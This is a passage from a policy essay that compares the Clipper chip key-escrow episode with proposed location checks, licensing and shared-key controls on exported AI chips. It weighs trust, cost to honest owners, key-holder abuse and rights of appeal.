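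3. The chip at the other end would not decrypt anything until it had received a copy that looked valid.
4. Police with legal authority could intercept the call, read the serial number and ask two government agencies for their halves of that chip's permanent key. With both halves, they could recover the session key and listen.

The agencies were the Treasury and the standards agency NIST. Clipper's cipher had 80-bit keys, so an eavesdropper without the government's help would have had about 16 million times as many keys to try as with DES. The NSA kept the cipher secret.

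Buying a Clipper phone was voluntary, but the government hoped its own purchases would make the chip a standard. It also let companies export Clipper products freely while requiring an arms licence to export other strong encryption. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that when NIST asked for public comments, two of the 320 it received were favourable. The government adopted the technology as a federal standard in February 1994 anyway. A month later, a poll found that 80 per cent of Americans opposed it.

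### The flaw

Matt Blaze worked at Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research division. The NSA gave him a computer card containing a related chip and agreed to let him publish his findings. He wanted to know what stopped people from using the cipher without sending the police a copy of the session key.

The receiving chip couldn't read the copy, because it didn't know the other chip's permanent key. It relied instead on a 16-bit checksum, a short number that shows whether data is intact. A 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could use trial and error to find a meaningless copy that passed the check. Two people could then use the government's cipher without the government being able to listen.

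*The New York Times* put the story on its front page in June 1994. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* said the search took 28 minutes, far too long for setting up a phone call. It also defended key escrow on the grounds that anyone who wanted to avoid wiretaps would more likely take the easier route of buying a device without escrow or encrypting the call a second time.

Critics had already raised that problem. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would use a code if the government held the keys. Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free encryption program, had been available since 1991. In June 1993 a software trade group counted 143 foreign encryption products on the market and 133 American ones.

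### Why Clipper failed

The technical flaw was probably the easiest problem to fix. Adding 16 bits to the checksum would have stretched the 28-minute search to about three and a half years, but it would not have given anybody a reason to buy the phone.

Blaze thinks the plan would have failed even without the flaw, largely because ordinary software could by then encrypt messages at almost no extra cost, while Clipper needed special hardware. AT&T was the only company to build a full product around it, and charged over $1,000. Blaze writes in a photo caption, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, that the government was the only major customer and that most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years.

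The political causes are harder to rank. For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people from government, industry and campaign groups in 2021. Most thought the decisive factor was the technology industry's warning that foreigners would not buy American products with escrowed keys. None named Blaze's paper as the main cause, whereas Kehl and colleagues call the paper the "final death blow".

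The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because one is about the Clipper proposal and the other is about key escrow as a policy, which lasted longer. The digital rights group EFF considers Clipper to have failed by 1996. The administration went on to propose software versions of key escrow, with private companies holding the keys, and offered to relax export rules for firms that cooperated. It gave up around the end of 1997, after the European Commission had rejected the idea and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had declined to support it. In September 1999 it dropped nearly all limits on exporting consumer encryption.

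Eleven people's memories of events more than 20 years earlier are limited evidence. One of the eleven, a former NSA official, gave more weight to court rulings and public anger. The industry's claim about foreign buyers didn't have to be true to be politically powerful. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former general counsel, told Jarvis and Martin that "nobody looked too closely" at it.

### Is a location check another Clipper?

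NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, argues that a built-in control would create a single point of failure for hackers to attack, and cites Clipper as proof. It likens a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. The company does not object to monitoring software that customers can choose to use.

CAIS Action Fund replies that checking a chip's location by timing its answers differs from Clipper because it needs only new software, can't read the chip's data, and would be run openly by companies rather than by a secret agency. The reply is convincing about what the check can do, since a server that times an answer can't see what the chip is computing or make it stop. The server also needs only the chips' public keys, not a list of secret keys like the one that would have opened every Clipper phone.

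The reply's claim that the chip's owner would control the software is weaker. A smuggler who controls the software will switch it off, so a location check works only if somebody penalises owners whose chips stop responding. That makes the check compulsory, unlike Nvidia's own tools, although it is enforced by law rather than by a switch inside the chip.

Offline licensing is much closer to Clipper. A licensing authority could stop a chip by refusing to renew its permit, which is the power Nvidia compared to a parking brake, though it couldn't listen to anything. The authority's signing key would also be as tempting to steal as Clipper's list.

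The markets for Clipper and AI chips differ more than the technology does. Clipper had to compete with free software that anybody could copy. AI chips have to be manufactured, and Huawei can't yet make enough good ones to replace Nvidia's. Clipper also offered law-abiding buyers little that other products didn't, while a location check on a chip might persuade the US government to approve a sale it would otherwise refuse. An unpopular control on AI chips could therefore last much longer than Clipper did.

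### Distrust as a reason to switch

On 31 July 2025, a few days before Nvidia published its objection, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chip, Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. According to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking, and said US experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were "mature". The Chip Security Act, which proposed controls for future chips, was still only a bill, but it had already helped cast suspicion on the chips Nvidia was selling.

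Beijing already wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so the suspicion also suited its aims. The summons is evidence of distrust, or at least of a government willing to encourage it, but not evidence that this led any buyer to change supplier. The fear had some basis, though. Jarvis and Martin recount a 2013 report in *The New York Times*, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had deliberately weakened a random number generator in an international encryption standard. Microsoft and others had included the generator in their products.

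A buyer doesn't need proof of a backdoor to act on such a fear. Let A be the advantage of an American chip over a rival's, q the chance, in the buyer's view, that somebody will shut it off, and L the loss if they do. The American chip is worth buying only if

A > qL.

Suppose the chip is worth $10,000 more than a Chinese one over its life, and a shutdown would cost its owner $100,000 in lost work (both figures are invented). The buyer will accept any shutdown risk below 10 per cent. If Chinese chips improve until the advantage is only $2,000, the buyer will switch once the risk exceeds 2 per cent.

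Denials do little to lower q, because a researcher can hardly prove that a chip with 80 billion transistors has no hidden switch. Buyers may therefore be less afraid of a control that everybody can inspect than of a rumoured secret one. A buyer who expects a dispute with the country that holds the keys would still fear the open control.

American software companies have lost sales over encryption before, though more because of export restrictions than distrust. In 1998 a US presidential advisory committee found that American software companies were teaming up with foreign encryption suppliers. It concluded that American policy had helped companies in Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Russia and Israel.

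### Rules that nobody can argue with

Some objections would remain even if a control worked perfectly and everybody trusted the key-holder. Roger Brownsword, a British legal scholar, writes about "technological management", or design that leaves people no practical way to break a rule, such as a golf cart that GPS confines to the path. A golfer in this cart doesn't consider a reason and decide to follow it, as a golfer who obeys a sign does. Brownsword concludes that such a control isn't a norm, since it only determines what is possible and impossible.

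Mireille Hildebrandt, a Dutch lawyer and philosopher, points out that modern law consists of written text. Officials have to interpret text, so the people it governs can argue for another reading before it affects them. Rules in code take effect without that step, so Hildebrandt wants designers to build systems that include ways to challenge a decision.

People could see and challenge the export rules that Clipper's supporters relied on. In 1994 an engineer, Phil Karn, asked the State Department whether he could export a book on cryptography. It said that he could export the book but not a disk containing the same code. Because officials had to give an answer, Karn could publicise it and sue, although a judge dismissed his case. An upload filter enforcing the same rule would have blocked the file without giving him a decision to publicise or challenge.

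Rigid rules also block lawful conduct, because a device can detect a computation but not its purpose. A rule against searching for software flaws would stop people who want to repair them as well as people who want to exploit them, because, as Petrie and colleagues acknowledge, flexHEG's guarantee processor couldn't distinguish between the two.

A rule that nobody can break also leaves no room for justified disobedience. US customs investigated Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, after it spread abroad. He said he had shared it only with Americans. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason, and within four years the government had abandoned most of its rule against exporting encryption. If networks had been able to stop encryption software at the border, PGP could not have spread abroad and shown how little the rule achieved. This objection is weak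 against safeguards on biological weapons, which hardly anybody could justify breaking, but much stronger against a licence that determines who may use large amounts of computing at all.

*Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (Ződi and Bódig, 2025, *Cambridge Law Journal*) argues that Brownsword and Hildebrandt exaggerate how new this is. Modern states already govern largely through technical requirements, such as safety standards for buildings and vehicles, which shape conduct in advance instead of punishing it later. When code removes a user's choice, the law applies instead to the people who design, own and supervise the system, who still have choices and can still be held responsible. A regulator can, for example, tell the golf club to reprogram the cart that the golfer can't disobey.

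That correction is useful because it identifies whom to challenge. It doesn't answer the worries about freedom, which Ződi and Bódig expressly set aside. It works best when the users and the rule-makers belong to the same political system. American voters can remove the politicians who set the rules for AI chips, but most of the chip owners who would be subject to those rules are abroad.

### The honest owner's bill

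Companies that obeyed the US export rules on encryption had to make a weak version of each product to sell abroad. Many found it too expensive to make two versions, so they sold the weak one at home as well. A rule aimed at foreigners therefore left law-abiding Americans with weaker protection, while criminals could download PGP, a strong encryption program.

Controls on AI chips could divide the burden in the same way. Suppose that a million chips are abroad, that smugglers would take 10,000 of them, and that a control costs each honest owner $50 per chip in staff time and interruptions (all three figures are invented). The honest owners pay $49.5 million in total. If the control prevents half the smuggling, that is $9,900 for each chip it stops from being smuggled, which looks reasonable for a chip worth $30,000. If the better-organised smugglers find a way round the control and it stops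 only 500 chips, the honest owners still pay $49.5 million, which is now $99,000 for each chip stopped.

Pings should burden owners less than that, because a chip can answer one in a fraction of a second. Licences burden them more, since a lost file or a late renewal can stop legitimate work.

Honest owners also bear most of the surveillance. CAIS Action Fund argues that tracking a chip's location adds little to it, because data centre operators already record each chip's temperature and power use, which can reveal when a company is training a model. Those records reveal more than a rough location does, but the operator collects them for its own purposes. A company may reasonably object more to sharing the location, because that information could reach a foreign government.

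### When the key-holder is the problem

Clipper's planners knew that the list of chip keys would be a target. Sessions warned that anyone who obtained the list could gain unauthorised access, and that the government would be locked out if it lost the list.

Their answer was to split each key so that neither half revealed anything about it. To split the key 1011, a computer picks a random number of the same length, say 0110, and gives it to one agency. The other agency gets 1101, which has a 1 wherever the key and the random number differ. Comparing the two halves in the same way restores the key, but either half alone is a random number.

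This protects against a thief or a corrupt official at one agency, but not much against a president, because the Treasury and NIST are both in the executive branch. Walker (1994), who ran a computer security company, testified that most Americans would accept compulsory escrow if a law established it and the courts held the keys. Zimmermann told the Senate in 1996 that he worried a democracy might one day elect very bad people, who would find the machinery already in place.

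Even without theft or corruption, the key-holder for AI chips could abuse its position by refusing licences to a rival's companies, or by threatening to refuse them during a trade dispute. The threat could work even if the key-holder never carried it out.

### Sharing the keys

If a group of states controlled flexHEG's rules, as its designers suggest, the number of signatures needed for a change would determine whether theft or deadlock was the greater danger. With five key-holders, the choices include:

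| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must steal | Holders who can block everyone by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | All 5 together |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | Any 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | Any 1 |

Suppose each of five holders has a 5 per cent chance of losing its key to a thief in a given year and, separately, a 5 per cent chance of refusing to sign. If three signatures are enough, the chance that thieves get enough keys is about one in 860, and so is the chance of deadlock. Requiring all five signatures makes it almost impossible for thieves to get enough keys, but raises the chance of deadlock to 23 per cent. These figures assume that the holders act independently, which allies often don't.

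Deadlock would be especially serious for flexHEG if its chips stopped working without regular updates, because states could then shut down everybody's chips by withholding their signatures. The designers would allow longer intervals between updates, but this would leave security flaws unpatched for longer. Even without deadlock, an urgent repair would have to wait while governments examined it.

Petrie and colleagues admit that such a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse", and consider approval by several major states the most important protection. They would also keep the mechanism that destroys a chip after tampering separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. The designers say that using flexHEG only to verify claims, without blocking anything, would give governments no new coercive power. That seems slightly too generous, because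 a government that can check compliance easily can threaten more people for failing to comply.

Shared control suits a treaty, in which each side wants assurance about the other, but not export controls, because China would not help sign the licences that kept chips out of China. Jarvis and Martin quote a more modest idea from Baker, to let each buyer's country hold the keys for products sold there. This might reassure buyers in Malaysia or Brazil, but the United States would then depend on those governments to act against smugglers.

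### Openness, limits and appeals

Publishing a control's design lets buyers look for hidden functions. Before Clipper went on sale, outside experts reviewed its secret cipher and found no significant risk. The flaw was in the escrow mechanism, and a sceptic found it because the NSA had provided a working device. Publishing a design also helps attackers, especially with hardware, which is slow to replace, though secrecy protects less now that AI can reconstruct hidden designs. The larger drawback is delay, because outsiders need months to review a design and must then check that the factory built what they reviewed.

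Limiting a control to one purpose, such as confirming that a chip is outside China, makes it less useful both to a future government with other plans and against new dangers. FlexHEG's main attraction is that its owners can change the rules with an update, but an update could also broaden a narrow rule. Petrie and colleagues list "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the possible rules, which would permanently guarantee some uses even if they later proved dangerous.

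A right of appeal needs a deadline. Judge Marilyn Patel, who ruled against the encryption export rules in the 1990s, faulted them for setting no time limit for decisions and providing no review by a court. Whether AI chips keep running during an appeal also matters. If 10,000 chips earn $2 an hour each, stopping them for a 30-day appeal costs their owner $14.4 million. If they keep running, a smuggler can get another month of training by filing an appeal. Slowing the chips would be a compromise, and the government could compensate owners who won.

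An expiry date can apply to the law or to the device. A law that lapses after five years forces legislators to review the evidence, though companies may delay spending on a control that could soon disappear. A chip could also unlock itself after several years, when it was too old to train leading models. Its owner would no longer depend on a distant key-holder, and nobody would have to keep signing keys safe for decades. However, a smuggler could store locked chips until they unlocked, since old chips still have uses. The unlocking date would also have to be fixed in the hardware before the sale, because a key-holder who could postpone it would still control the chip.
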